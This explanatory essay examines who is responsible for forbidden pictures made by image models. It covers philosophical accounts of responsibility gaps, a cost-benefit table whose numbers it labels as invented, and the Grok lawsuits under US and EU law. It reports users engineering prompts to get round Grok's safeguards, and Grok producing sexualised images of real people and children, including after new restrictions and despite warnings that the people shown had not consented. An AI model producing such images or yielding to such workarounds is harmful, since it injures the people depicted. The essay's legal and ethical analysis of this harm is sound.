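Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Its premise is that people are responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. For example, you are responsible if you burn your house down while using a candle normally, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

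One of Matthias's examples of a learning machine is a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory, and the lift's operators didn't choose to make the executive wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame any of them, and that society, which won't give up such machines, faces a "responsibility gap".

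The argument fits image models less well than it fits the lift. An image model's training normally ends before its release, so the developer can test the same model that users will get. Its output is still unpredictable, because nobody can tell from its weights what it will draw, users can type anything, and different starting noise gives a different picture. Matthias regards neural networks as partly out of their makers' control even after training, since testing is the only way to find out what they have learned.

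### Ways of closing the gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* divides philosophers into those who doubt that responsibility gaps exist, those who think they exist but aren't very worrying, and those who consider them a serious problem. They disagree partly about what people are entitled to expect. Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024) defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly feel somebody should bear, so a philosopher can close one either by finding more responsibility or by arguing that the feeling is mistaken. Oimann and Tollon's *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* suggests that the debate largely repeats an older one about the role that reactions such as resentment should play in a theory of responsibility.

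When nobody seems responsible for a bad outcome, Gong (2025), in *Closing the Responsibility Gap*, would assign responsibility first to the people who had earlier chosen to make the situation uncontrollable and expected to benefit from doing so. We similarly hold drunk drivers responsible because they chose to drink, even though they may have had little control at the moment of the crash. For image models, this points to whoever decided to release the model. But a hobbyist who gives away a dangerous model and expects nothing in return could do just as much harm, so the benefit condition may excuse some careless people.

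Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility to handle, not too little. On Kiener's test, you are answerable for a harm if you caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if you weren't at fault. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child purely by bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to walk away as if the accident had nothing to do with them. The driver owes the parents an explanation.

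By that standard, nearly everyone who helped build or run an image model is answerable for the harm it does. One objection is that victims may want somebody to take the blame, not just to explain. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for what they did, there might be no need for blame unless their answers revealed a fault. Kiener probably overestimates how much comfort an explanation gives, but the reply does separate answerability from blame, which the gap argument conflates. A company can owe its victims an answer whatever happened, and whether it also deserves blame depends on how careful it was.

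### The picture is a surprise, but the kind of picture isn't

The best argument against a responsibility gap for image models is that developers know what kind of failure to expect, even though nobody can predict which request will produce the next forbidden picture. The risk that models will combine concepts they learned separately into harmful images has been public since Okawa and colleagues' 2023 paper, and both Thorn and Black Forest Labs have taken it into account.

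Developers can use novelty as an excuse only for a limited time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an early computer worm, a self-copying program, and lost control when it spread much faster than expected. People could reasonably debate whether he was negligent, because hardly anyone had experience with worms. Nobody would accept that excuse today. Similarly, being surprised that an image model could combine concepts it had learned separately into harmful content was a fair excuse in 2021, but it isn't for a developer who releases a model in 2026.

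Matthias dismissed a version of this reply in a footnote, arguing that statistics don't help to decide who is responsible because knowing that 97% of lifts perform almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. That is true if the developer has to answer for predicting a particular picture. But developers decide whether to release a model and which filters to use, and the statistics are what they need to know for those decisions.

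Suppose a company's tests suggest that its service will leak an average of three forbidden pictures a week. If the leaks are independent, the chance of a week without any is about 5%. The company can hardly say that it didn't expect leaks, even if it couldn't predict which pictures would get through.

In another footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without properly warning people of its dangers. The same reasoning should also apply to a company that knows of a danger and fails to reduce it.

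Some of the gap remains. A developer knows it hasn't thought of every harmful pair like Zhang and colleagues' mosque and pig, but it can't guard against each one it has missed. If it has consulted widely and still misses one, there may be nobody to blame.

### When everyone contributes a little

When many people are at fault, it can be hard to say how much of the harm each is responsible for. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and exaggerated claims about reliability. Any one of these might have been harmless without the others.

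Cooper and colleagues list three other things that help people avoid answering for software: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and writing terms of service that disclaim liability. Grok's maker, xAI, has tried something similar to the last. It is suing a user it accuses of making CSAM and argues that its terms require the user to cover the cost of lawsuits against the company, according to Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026). Such terms might determine which of the two pays, but they can't determine what either owes the victims, who never agreed to them.

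People can be responsible for a harm even when many others contributed to it. Kiener argues that a small contribution is enough to make someone answerable, though people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer. But in practice, victims can't pursue every engineer, tester and manager, and Kiener thinks that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

That seems too pessimistic. Victims have good reason to start with whoever had the most control and the best chance of preventing the harm, usually a company rather than one of its engineers. Kiener also accepts that it can be right to approach the more responsible people first.

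It is also a poor excuse for a developer to say that the user would have found another model. In Kiener's view, the person whose system actually helped to cause the harm has to answer for it, even if another system would otherwise have caused it. It is still sensible to ask before release how much risk a model would add, and Black Forest Labs had rival models tested partly to find out.

### Is the user the author?

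A more direct challenge is that the person who asks for a forbidden picture, not the toolmaker, is its author. The user alone wanted the picture, knew what it would show and freely chose to make it. Nobody blames a pencil manufacturer for a forged signature, and it is hard to see how anyone could sell a camera if toolmakers were responsible for every misuse.

This is a good argument for blaming the user, but others may be to blame too. One person's responsibility doesn't have to reduce another's. Kiener adopts the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. If two assassins shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed, each is fully, but not solely, responsible for the death.

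Image generation is more like a case where two assassins shoot someone and it takes both bullets to kill, because the picture needs both the user's request and the company's model. Philosophers disagree about whether needing both bullets makes each assassin less responsible. Kiener explains that the answer depends on what causation is. If causing a death means supplying the force behind it, each assassin supplied only part. If it means making the difference between life and death, each assassin fully did so, since the victim would have survived if either had not fired. Kiener thinks both assassins must answer for the whole death in either case. So it is disputable whether the user and the company are each fully to blame for a harmful picture, but the claim that each must answer for all of the harm is much more secure.

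Pencils are also a poor comparison for an online image service. A pencil adds no skill, and its manufacturer never sees what people draw. The service receives the request, can refuse it, and makes the picture on its own computers. If it rewrites requests to add details, as Asato alleges, it also helps decide what the picture shows.

Toolmakers can bear more of the blame if they encourage misuse. Techdirt criticizes Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, for publicly joining in when users were asking Grok to put people in bikinis. A company can't easily blame users for a type of request that its chief promoted.

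### How much care is enough?

If developers can foresee forbidden pictures but can't prevent all of them, blame depends on whether they took reasonable care. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. For a service that handles many requests, P × L becomes the number of harmful pictures that the precaution would prevent, multiplied by the harm each one does.

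Every number in the table below is invented, including the $50,000 assigned to the harm of one picture. Each row shows only what that precaution adds to the ones above it.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Pictures prevented a year | Harm prevented | Careless to leave out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter the training data | $200,000 | 100 | $5 million | Yes |
| Add an output filter | $3 million | 900 | $45 million | Yes |
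| Make the output filter stricter | $4 million | 50 | $2.5 million | No |

Most of the downside in the last row would come from blocking harmless requests. The top row is realistic in one respect, since Friedrich and colleagues found that light filtering barely affected picture quality. A precaution can be well worth taking even if it prevents only a small part of the harm, so the fact that data filtering is imperfect doesn't excuse a developer for skipping it.

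The formula is much less convincing when the harm is grave. Raising the value assigned to one picture from $50,000 to $90,000 would change the "No" in the last row to "Yes", and nobody can show that either figure is right for a sexual image of a child. Estimates of rare leaks can also easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and preventing 500 pictures instead of 50 would also change the answer to "Yes".

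Even with better numbers, the formula would have a deeper problem, because it adds up costs and benefits regardless of who gets them. The company and its customers save $4 million, while the harm falls on 50 people who gained nothing from the service and never agreed to the risk. Many people would say that no such saving justifies knowingly letting that harm happen.

But ignoring costs also causes problems, because the only way to be sure of preventing every forbidden picture is to have no image models, and the same reasoning would ban cameras. A reasonable compromise is to weight the comparison heavily towards safety. British workplace-safety law does something like this by requiring employers to reduce a risk unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate. If a developer had to spend up to ten times the value of the harm prevented, it would have to make the output filter stricter, because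 the $4 million cost is well below the $25 million limit.

The developer should also apply the comparison to the photo-editing feature itself. If no affordable filter can stop users from undressing real people in uploaded photographs, the reasonable precaution may be to stop letting them edit photographs of people.

### Three cases

A determined user might try dozens of wordings on a company's service until one produces a sexual image of a real person. The user knowingly and intentionally caused the harm, so the user is fully to blame. The company didn't intend the harm, but safeguards are meant to stop people who try to get round them. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports xAI's claim that the user it is suing engineered prompts to defeat Grok's protections. If that is true, the user's conduct is worse, but the protections may still have been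 inadequate.

How the company responded to the failed attempts matters more, since each one was a warning. xAI says in its complaint, as quoted by Techdirt, that it suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and made 73,604 reports of suspected CSAM to NCMEC. These figures don't show how many of the users got their pictures before they were suspended or reported. A company also has less of an excuse once others have told it about a weakness. Claims Journal says that Reuters found Grok still making sexualised images in February 2026, after xAI had introduced new restrictions, even when users warned that the people shown had not consented.

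**An ordinary user** asks for a harmless picture and gets a forbidden one. The user has done nothing wrong, at least until they decide to keep it or share it. Nobody intended the harm, so this is the closest of the three cases to Matthias's lift. But there is also no wrongdoer whom the company could blame for the picture, and the argument that users author what they request doesn't apply, because this user didn't request it.

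The company could foresee accidents of this kind, because even very rare ones add up on a service that makes billions of pictures. It is to blame if it tested only adversarial prompts or skipped an output filter that would have caught the picture. If it took every reasonable precaution, it is in the lorry driver's position. It doesn't deserve blame, but it owes an explanation to the user and to anyone the picture depicts.

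Someone who downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes it to produce forbidden pictures and shares the result is to blame for the pictures they make, and shares the blame for those that other people make with the altered copy. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) points out that the original developer has no control over what the model generates, because it released only the model and not an app.

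But the developer chose to give up that control. On Gong's view, we should judge the developer by that choice, which is hard to do fairly. Black Forest Labs says its founding team's open models have been downloaded more than 400 million times, and a developer with that many downloads can be certain that somebody will try to misuse its work. Data filtering and suppression training are reasonable precautions, but fine-tuning removed nearly all the protection in Creţu and colleagues' experiments. The only precaution sure to work is keeping the weights private, which would take the model away from every researcher and small business that uses it honestly.

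Whether publishing was careless therefore depends largely on how much the release added to what people could already do. A developer that publishes the first open model able to make a new kind of harmful picture bears much more responsibility than one that publishes the twentieth. A website that hosts the stranger's altered copy has an easier choice. Once it knows what the copy is for, it can delete it with almost no effort, and it shares the blame if it doesn't.

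## Who is liable under United States law?

In the United States, the main test of who is liable for prohibited AI-generated images is a group of lawsuits over xAI's chatbot Grok. (xAI merged with SpaceX in 2026 and then changed its name.) All the lawsuits were filed in 2026, and their claims about what xAI knew and did are still allegations.

### The Grok incident

xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes pictures and videos, to paying users of X in August 2025, and promoted a "spicy mode" that could produce nudity. That same month, fifteen groups asked regulators to investigate it. One of them repeated the request the following January, in Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026), which explains that the feature had originally been part of a separate app that made real photographs harder to use.

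X then built Grok's editing tools into the social network in late 2025, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). A stranger could now take a photograph from someone's post, have Grok alter it and publish the result on the same site. On 31 December, Musk asked Grok for a picture of himself in a bikini. Requests for sexualised pictures of real people rose sharply after that, according to *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp* (2026), a complaint that the law firm Lieff Cabraser filed for three teenagers from Tennessee.

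The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. According to the complaint, the group reviewed a random sample of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It estimated that 3 million (65%) were sexualised and that 23,000 of those (0.5% of the total) appeared to show children. In a separate estimate quoted by the North Carolina Department of Justice, The New York Times counted 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 41%, or about 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

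The two estimates are closer than they look, because the newspaper's figure is a minimum and covers only women. Neither is a count of illegal images, because many of the pictures showed people in bikinis and it is hard to judge from a picture whether someone is under 18.

Even so, this was very different from the rare leaks that OpenAI measured. By every estimate, well over a third of what Grok made on X was sexualised, and most of its output was what users had asked for. These cases may therefore not settle what a company owes when it has good filters and a few pictures still get through.

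In early January, xAI restricted Grok's image editing in replies on X to paying subscribers. Lieff Cabraser objects that a paywall doesn't prevent abusive images and only ensures that xAI profits from them. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok, with adult content switched on, was supposed to allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not real ones. Later that month, according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office, a group of state attorneys general wrote to xAI that its "limited measures" seemed to have reduced the number of images, but that they wanted proof the measures would last.

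### Who is suing whom

| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Defendant | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January | People whose photographs Grok altered | xAI | Sexualised images made without consent |
| 16 March, expanded in July | Five people pictured as minors | xAI, and since July Stability AI | CSAM, defective design, negligence |
| 24 March | City of Baltimore | xAI, X and SpaceX | Misleading consumers |
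| July | xAI | A Grok user | Breaking the terms of service |
| August | An abuse survivor | xAI | Training Grok on abusive images it had made |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon, separately | SpaceX, X and xAI | Misleading consumers |

The lead plaintiff in the January case is a South Carolina woman who posted a photograph of herself fully clothed. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini, according to *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok Undressing Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026).

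The judge in that case has made at least two procedural rulings against xAI, neither of which decides whether the company is liable. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that the women may keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. In September the judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

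### Does Section 230 cover pictures that a company's own model makes?

xAI might be able to stop many of these claims before anyone argues about safeguards. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. This is why people who are defamed on social media can usually sue the person who wrote the post but not the website. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, identified the law as a likely battleground the day after the teenagers sued.

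The protection doesn't extend to content the company helped create. The act treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. In a 2008 case against the flat-sharing site Roommates.com, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

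xAI's best argument is that the user contributed everything that matters. The user picked the photograph and wrote the request, and Grok carried it out, much as photo-editing software would. The teenagers' complaint answers that the uploaded photographs were perfectly lawful and became CSAM only when xAI's model altered them on xAI's servers.

The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument on this point. The user provides an image of a face and a sentence of text, and the model generates the rest of the picture from what it learned in training, so it is hard to argue that the company had no part in creating it.

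In March 2026, a California federal court took a similar view of advertisements made with Meta's own generative tools in *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, think platforms may lose Section 230's protection for such advertisements if other courts follow the decision. But the court was only deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed the plaintiffs' allegations were true. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the decision doesn't bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

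Companies that lose this argument early may also have to wait a long time to appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeals against rulings that denied it Section 230 protection from some claims (Nguyen, 2026, *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). If xAI lost on the same point in California, it would probably have to hand over internal documents and perhaps go through a trial before it could appeal. Its safety tests could then become evidence.

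Section 230 would probably still protect X if a user made a picture with another company's model and uploaded it. The law is a poor fit for Stability AI because nobody accuses the company of hosting the pictures.

### Defective design

A manufacturer that took care can still be liable for a defective product. To win on this theory, the teenagers must show that Grok is a product, that its design was defective when xAI released it, that people used it in an intended or foreseeable way, and that the defect was a substantial cause of their injuries.

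California law gives the plaintiffs two ways to prove the defect. They can show that Grok was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, they can show that its design caused the harm, and xAI then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

The plaintiffs' main argument is based on a model's ability to combine concepts. They claim in their complaint that a model able to make sexual images of adults "cannot be prevented" from making them of minors, so the only safe design is one that makes no sexually explicit images at all. Creţu and colleagues' experiments partly support this, since their filtered models could still draw children wearing glasses. But an output filter can block a picture that the model is able to draw, so it would be more accurate to say that nobody can guarantee such a model won't produce CSAM.

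The plaintiffs also allege that every other major company designed its image tools without the ability to make sexually explicit content. OpenAI's tests suggest otherwise, since its protection against such content depends almost entirely on filters. Its model may well be able to make explicit pictures, but very few reach the user. Relying on filters this way is still a safer design that xAI could have copied, and the plaintiffs may not need to show more than that.

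xAI can reply that Grok is a service and not a product, that the user's crime caused the harm, and that a ban on all sexual images would deprive adults of lawful content. The last point has some force, but it defends only half of what Grok did. Letting users generate imaginary adults doesn't require letting them undress real people in photographs.

A manufacturer has to design for the misuse it can expect, so foreseeability matters here even though carelessness doesn't. A company that tells the public its product is safe raises the level of safety an ordinary user expects, which makes the first kind of defect easier to prove.

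### The harder case against Stability AI

The plaintiffs added Stability AI as a defendant because of an app on one perpetrator's phone. In their March complaint, they alleged that the app used Grok. In the amended complaint, they allege that it "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools", according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The change shows how hard it can be for a victim to find out whose model made a picture. The plaintiffs will need evidence from the app's maker to prove that it used Stability AI's tools.

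Lieff Cabraser says Stability AI trained early models on a dataset known to contain CSAM, and removed safety restrictions when a safer version proved unpopular. Both claims call for some caution. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* traces the first claim to a 2023 Stanford study published after Stability AI had released the early models, so the study alone can't show what the company knew at the time.

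There is better evidence of what Stability AI knew by late 2022. The company can hardly say that it didn't foresee the combination, since its founder, Emad Mostaque, had publicly given that combination as a reason for filtering. Its release notes confirm that it later loosened the filter, although it said this was to improve pictures of people.

Causation is much harder to prove. The plaintiffs would have to show that the stronger filter would probably have prevented the pictures of them. But the version they cite as safer still produced plenty of nudity in Gandikota and colleagues' test, and an app maker could have undone much of the filter's effect by fine-tuning.

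The plaintiffs could reply that restrictive models are less popular, so fewer people might have built "nudify" apps on Stable Diffusion if every version had been as restrictive as version 2. Michigan Public cites research from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, MIT and elsewhere which found that people used version 2 much less than the versions before and after it, and that a later version produced a higher share of sexual and other adult content. The argument is plausible for the market as a whole, but it doesn't prove that this particular app would not have existed.

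Stability AI can also argue that the app's maker changed the product after its release. The company told reporters that it has "implemented robust safeguards" and that any suggestion that safety isn't a top priority is "categorically wrong".

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the plaintiffs must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the harm. The Learned Hand formula is one way to assess whether the company took reasonable care. A company that did isn't liable for negligence, even if a forbidden image got past its filters.

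The case that xAI could foresee the harm is strong. The fifteen groups complained about Grok Imagine more than four months before the flood of images. xAI could also have learned from Okawa and colleagues' work, or from Thorn's guidance, that image models combine concepts. Once the images began to appear in public at the end of December, xAI could see the harm directly.

The complaint's claim that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards is less convincing. The plaintiffs list written instructions to the model as one of those safeguards, but they also acknowledge that Grok apparently had an instruction not to create CSAM. xAI also made tens of thousands of reports of suspected CSAM to NCMEC. The plaintiffs would do better to argue that the safeguards were inadequate. They have some evidence for that, including published instructions that told Grok to assume good intent and not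 to read certain words as a sign that someone was under age.

A newer lawsuit, a proposed class action filed in August, makes the more serious claim that xAI used Grok's abusive outputs as training data, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, xAI was adding the kind of material that data filtering is meant to remove. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiments, models trained on a larger share of unsafe images produced unsafe output more often. Nobody knows whether Grok would respond in the same way, but few juries would consider the practice reasonable care.

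The plaintiffs also criticise what xAI did after finding abuse. One of them, Jane Doe 4, says her stepfather used Grok to turn a single photograph of her as a child into about 7,000 sexual images. xAI sent NCMEC one report about her, in February 2026. The amended complaint says the report left out the generated images and the user's IP address, and that xAI ignored investigators who asked for them. Lieff Cabraser says NCMEC found that 90% of xAI's reports were of no practical use to the police. But NCMEC has complained about thin reports from many companies and, according to Michigan Public, said the law didn't require companies to include enough information to act on. Poor reporting may have let the abuse continue longer, but it can't have caused the images Grok had already made.

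xAI's best defence is that the harm came from other people's crimes. American courts are often reluctant to make one person pay for another's deliberate wrongdoing. They do so more readily when the crime was the very danger that made the conduct careless, such as when a landlord leaves a broken lock on a front door and a burglar walks in. A company that releases a photo editor with weak restrictions on undressing people is in a similar position.

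A company's own estimate of its leak rate can help either side in a lawsuit. It proves that the company expected some forbidden pictures to get through, but it may also show that the company took the danger seriously. Avoiding tests to stay ignorant wouldn't help much, because a negligent company is liable for what it should have known. The legal limits on testing for CSAM partly excuse developers for not testing, but they didn't stop xAI from checking whether its editor would undress people in photos of consenting adults.

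### Laws against CSAM

The teenagers also rely on Masha's Law, a federal statute that lets victims of certain child sexual abuse crimes claim either their actual losses or a fixed $150,000. They accuse xAI of producing, distributing and possessing CSAM. If a court accepted the claims, a class of 1,000 victims would be entitled to $150 million.

The legal definition of CSAM covers a photograph of an identifiable child that someone has altered to look sexually explicit. The complaint cites several appeals court decisions holding that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect such images. Cases over pictures of wholly imaginary children, even realistic ones, are harder to win because the Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on such pictures in 2002.

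The plaintiffs' case is weakest on knowledge, because all the crimes they list require the defendant to act "knowingly". xAI can argue that its servers made and delivered the pictures automatically and that no employee knew they existed. The plaintiffs reply that xAI knew Grok could make CSAM and that people were using it to do so.

A company that knows its service must be producing some illegal images may not knowingly possess any particular one. A filter's leak rate is good evidence of the first kind of knowledge but little evidence of the second. Jane Doe 4 may be able to overcome this problem, since xAI reported her case to NCMEC and can't easily deny all knowledge of it. But that argument would cover only material xAI kept or delivered after it noticed. A company's public claim that its filter blocks CSAM doesn't prove knowledge either, unless internal documents show that the company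 knew the filter was failing.

The plaintiffs also accuse xAI of profiting from sex trafficking. This claim looks like a stretch because it treats generating an image as a "commercial sex act". They may have included it partly because Section 230 has an exception for some trafficking claims, so it might survive if their other claims fail.

### What the Take It Down Act adds

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without their consent. It covers realistic AI-generated images as well as photographs. Websites and apps that mainly carry users' content must also give victims a way to ask for removal. After a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these removal rules, which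 took effect in May 2026.

The removal duty would have done little about the Grok incident even if it had already applied. The act defines intimate images roughly as those that show nudity or sexual conduct, so it leaves out most of the bikini pictures. The duty also begins only after a victim finds an image and complains, and by then other people may have saved it.

The act doesn't forbid a company from releasing a model that makes intimate images, or require it to filter training data, prompts or outputs. It also doesn't cover pictures that a user generates but never publishes, or Stability AI's decision to publish its model weights. Victims can't use the act to sue a platform that ignores their requests, and must rely on the commission to enforce it.

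Foreseeability therefore matters less here than in any of the other theories. A platform has to remove an image within 48 hours of receiving a request, whether or not it expected such images.

Some states want to regulate the tools as well as the images. Minnesota passed a law against "nudify" technology, and xAI sued to block the law in the summer of 2026. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticizes the law as too broad, but reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent.

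### Misleading claims about safety

Virginia, Oregon and Baltimore have avoided many of these difficulties by suing over what the companies told the public. Under consumer protection law, a state mainly has to prove that the company said something misleading, or hid something important, in its dealings with consumers. It doesn't have to prove which model made a particular picture, or that a user's crime wasn't the real cause of the harm. Section 230 is also less of an obstacle, because a company's statements about its own product aren't somebody else's information.

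Baltimore, the first to sue, says xAI broke the city's consumer protection rules by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant for everyday people, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), the city asks for civil penalties and a court order.

Virginia says the companies deliberately concealed risks and misrepresented what safeguards they had and how well they enforced them. Its attorney general, Jay Jones, says in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX* that "false reassurances" misled millions of Virginians with X accounts. Those Virginians would include people who never used Grok but posted photographs because they thought the site was safe.

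Oregon goes further and alleges that the companies failed to disclose serious defects they knew about, and that merely offering Grok without adequate safeguards was an "unconscionable" trade practice. Its attorney general, Dan Rayfield, says SpaceX treated the lack of safeguards as "a feature, not a bug" (Duncan, 2026, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok Accountable*). If the court accepts the unconscionability claim, a company could be liable under Oregon's consumer law for releasing an unsafe model even if the company had made no promises about it.

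| | Virginia | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements about safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Hiding known problems | Yes | Yes |
| Offering the tool without adequate safeguards | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty for each wilful violation | $2,500 | $25,000 |

The penalties depend on how the courts count violations. Popular AI reports that Oregon wants the court to count every misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic separately. A hundred violations would then cost up to $2.5 million in Oregon, compared with $250,000 in Virginia. Both sums are small for a company the size of SpaceX. A court order to change Grok, which both states have requested, could matter much more.

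X's safety team responded on the day the states sued, saying that X and Grok prohibit sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people without their consent, that users had deliberately got round the safeguards, and that the company had since tightened them. This is a reasonable response to a claim that xAI wanted people to make CSAM. It is weaker against a claim that xAI falsely reassured the public, because safeguards that many ordinary users can get round may not be what the public was promised.

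The companies could also argue that nobody could have thought Grok was strict, because xAI advertised a spicy mode. But people can expect a tool to draw imaginary nudes and still believe that it won't make nudes from their own photographs. Musk made this distinction in his statement of 14 January. Whether Grok followed it is a question of fact, and Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results shortly before it sued.

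Foreseeability matters here for a different reason than in negligence. If a company told the public that its filters worked while its internal tests showed that they often failed, the tests would be evidence of deception. The safest course is to publish claims specific enough to check, but even a true figure can mislead. OpenAI's 99.1% safe rate, for example, might do so in an advertisement that didn't explain it. Simply calling a model "safe" is riskier, although courts often excuse vague boasts that no sensible buyer would rely on.

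### Can the company make the user pay?

xAI's July lawsuit against one of its users is about contract. xAI has to show that the man accepted its terms, broke them by making CSAM, and caused it a loss. Stanciuc writes that it seems to be the first case that an AI company has brought against a user over its own system's output. The man, from South Carolina, already faces criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors.

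If the accusations are true, the breach should be easy to prove. But even a complete victory wouldn't protect xAI from the cost of the other lawsuits, since one person is unlikely to have enough money to cover a class action.

The suit may also complicate xAI's defense in the other cases. It supports the company's argument that users defeat its safeguards on purpose, but to win, xAI has to say that Grok produced CSAM, which is one of the things the plaintiffs in those cases need to prove. They would still have to prove that xAI was careless or that its design was defective.

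xAI has used its terms to influence where people can sue it, too. After Ashley St. Clair, an influencer who has a child with Musk, sued in New York in January over sexual deepfakes of her, xAI sued her in Texas for breaking the X user agreement by suing in the wrong place, according to the Entertainment Law Review. X has told users since November 2024 to bring their cases in northern Texas, KQED reports.

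Those terms may not bind one plaintiff in the January class action, who isn't alleged to have used X. She says her father used Grok to alter pictures of her as a child, and she learned of it after the police arrested him.

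## Who is liable under European Union and United Kingdom law?

European law mostly separates compensation for people Grok undressed in photographs from regulators' efforts to fine the company and make it change the product. A company could therefore pay an enormous fine without its victims receiving anything.

The European Union has just changed both sets of rules. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, and a new product liability law covers products that reach the market from 9 December. Neither applied when Grok made its pictures in late 2025 and early 2026.

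### Suing over a defective product

The compensation rules are in the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive. It replaces a 1985 law, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive originally covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026", which left products launched on that day under neither law. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* fixed this by changing the date to 8 December.

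As with defective design claims in the United States, a company can be liable even if it took care. Software counts as a product even when people use it over the internet, so xAI would probably fail in Europe if it argued that Grok is a service. Free products count too, if a company supplies them in the course of business.

Suppose a company launches a photo editor in January 2027. A user uploads a picture of a colleague, turns it into a realistic nude and sends it round the office. The colleague develops depression, which a doctor diagnoses. She can sue the company even though she never used its product, but she has to prove that the editor was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

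A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, and after Grok, companies can no longer claim that they couldn't foresee people using a photo editor to undress others. Courts must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which could matter to a firm that sells safety filters. But a product probably isn't defective every time a harmful image gets past a filter, since nobody can reasonably expect a filter to be perfect.

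The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. Humiliation, fear and a ruined reputation don't qualify on their own. If the colleague had been miserable for months but never ill, she would have no claim under the directive. Once she proves the illness, she can recover her financial losses and, where national law allows, compensation for her suffering.

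The company's best argument may be that the harm came from a picture, and the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, exclude information from the meaning of "product". For example, nobody can use these rules to sue over the contents of an e-book. The colleague would answer that her complaint is about the software that made the picture. Her answer seems better, because the picture didn't exist until the software made it, but courts haven't yet had a chance to decide.

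### Easier proof

Victims rarely know how a company tested its filters. Under the directive, once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. For an image model, that evidence could include how often harmful images got past the filters, the filter settings and earlier complaints.

The court must presume that the product was defective if:

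- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use.

If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

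A company can only disclose evidence it has. If it never measured its leak rate, it has no measurement to disclose, so the directive's disclosure requirement does little to encourage testing.

Companies have a much weaker defence under the directive than under American law when somebody else committed the crime. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce a company's liability, and the company's terms of service can't limit what it owes a victim. The user's guilt wouldn't reduce the colleague's compensation, though she would still have to show that the defect was a cause of her illness.

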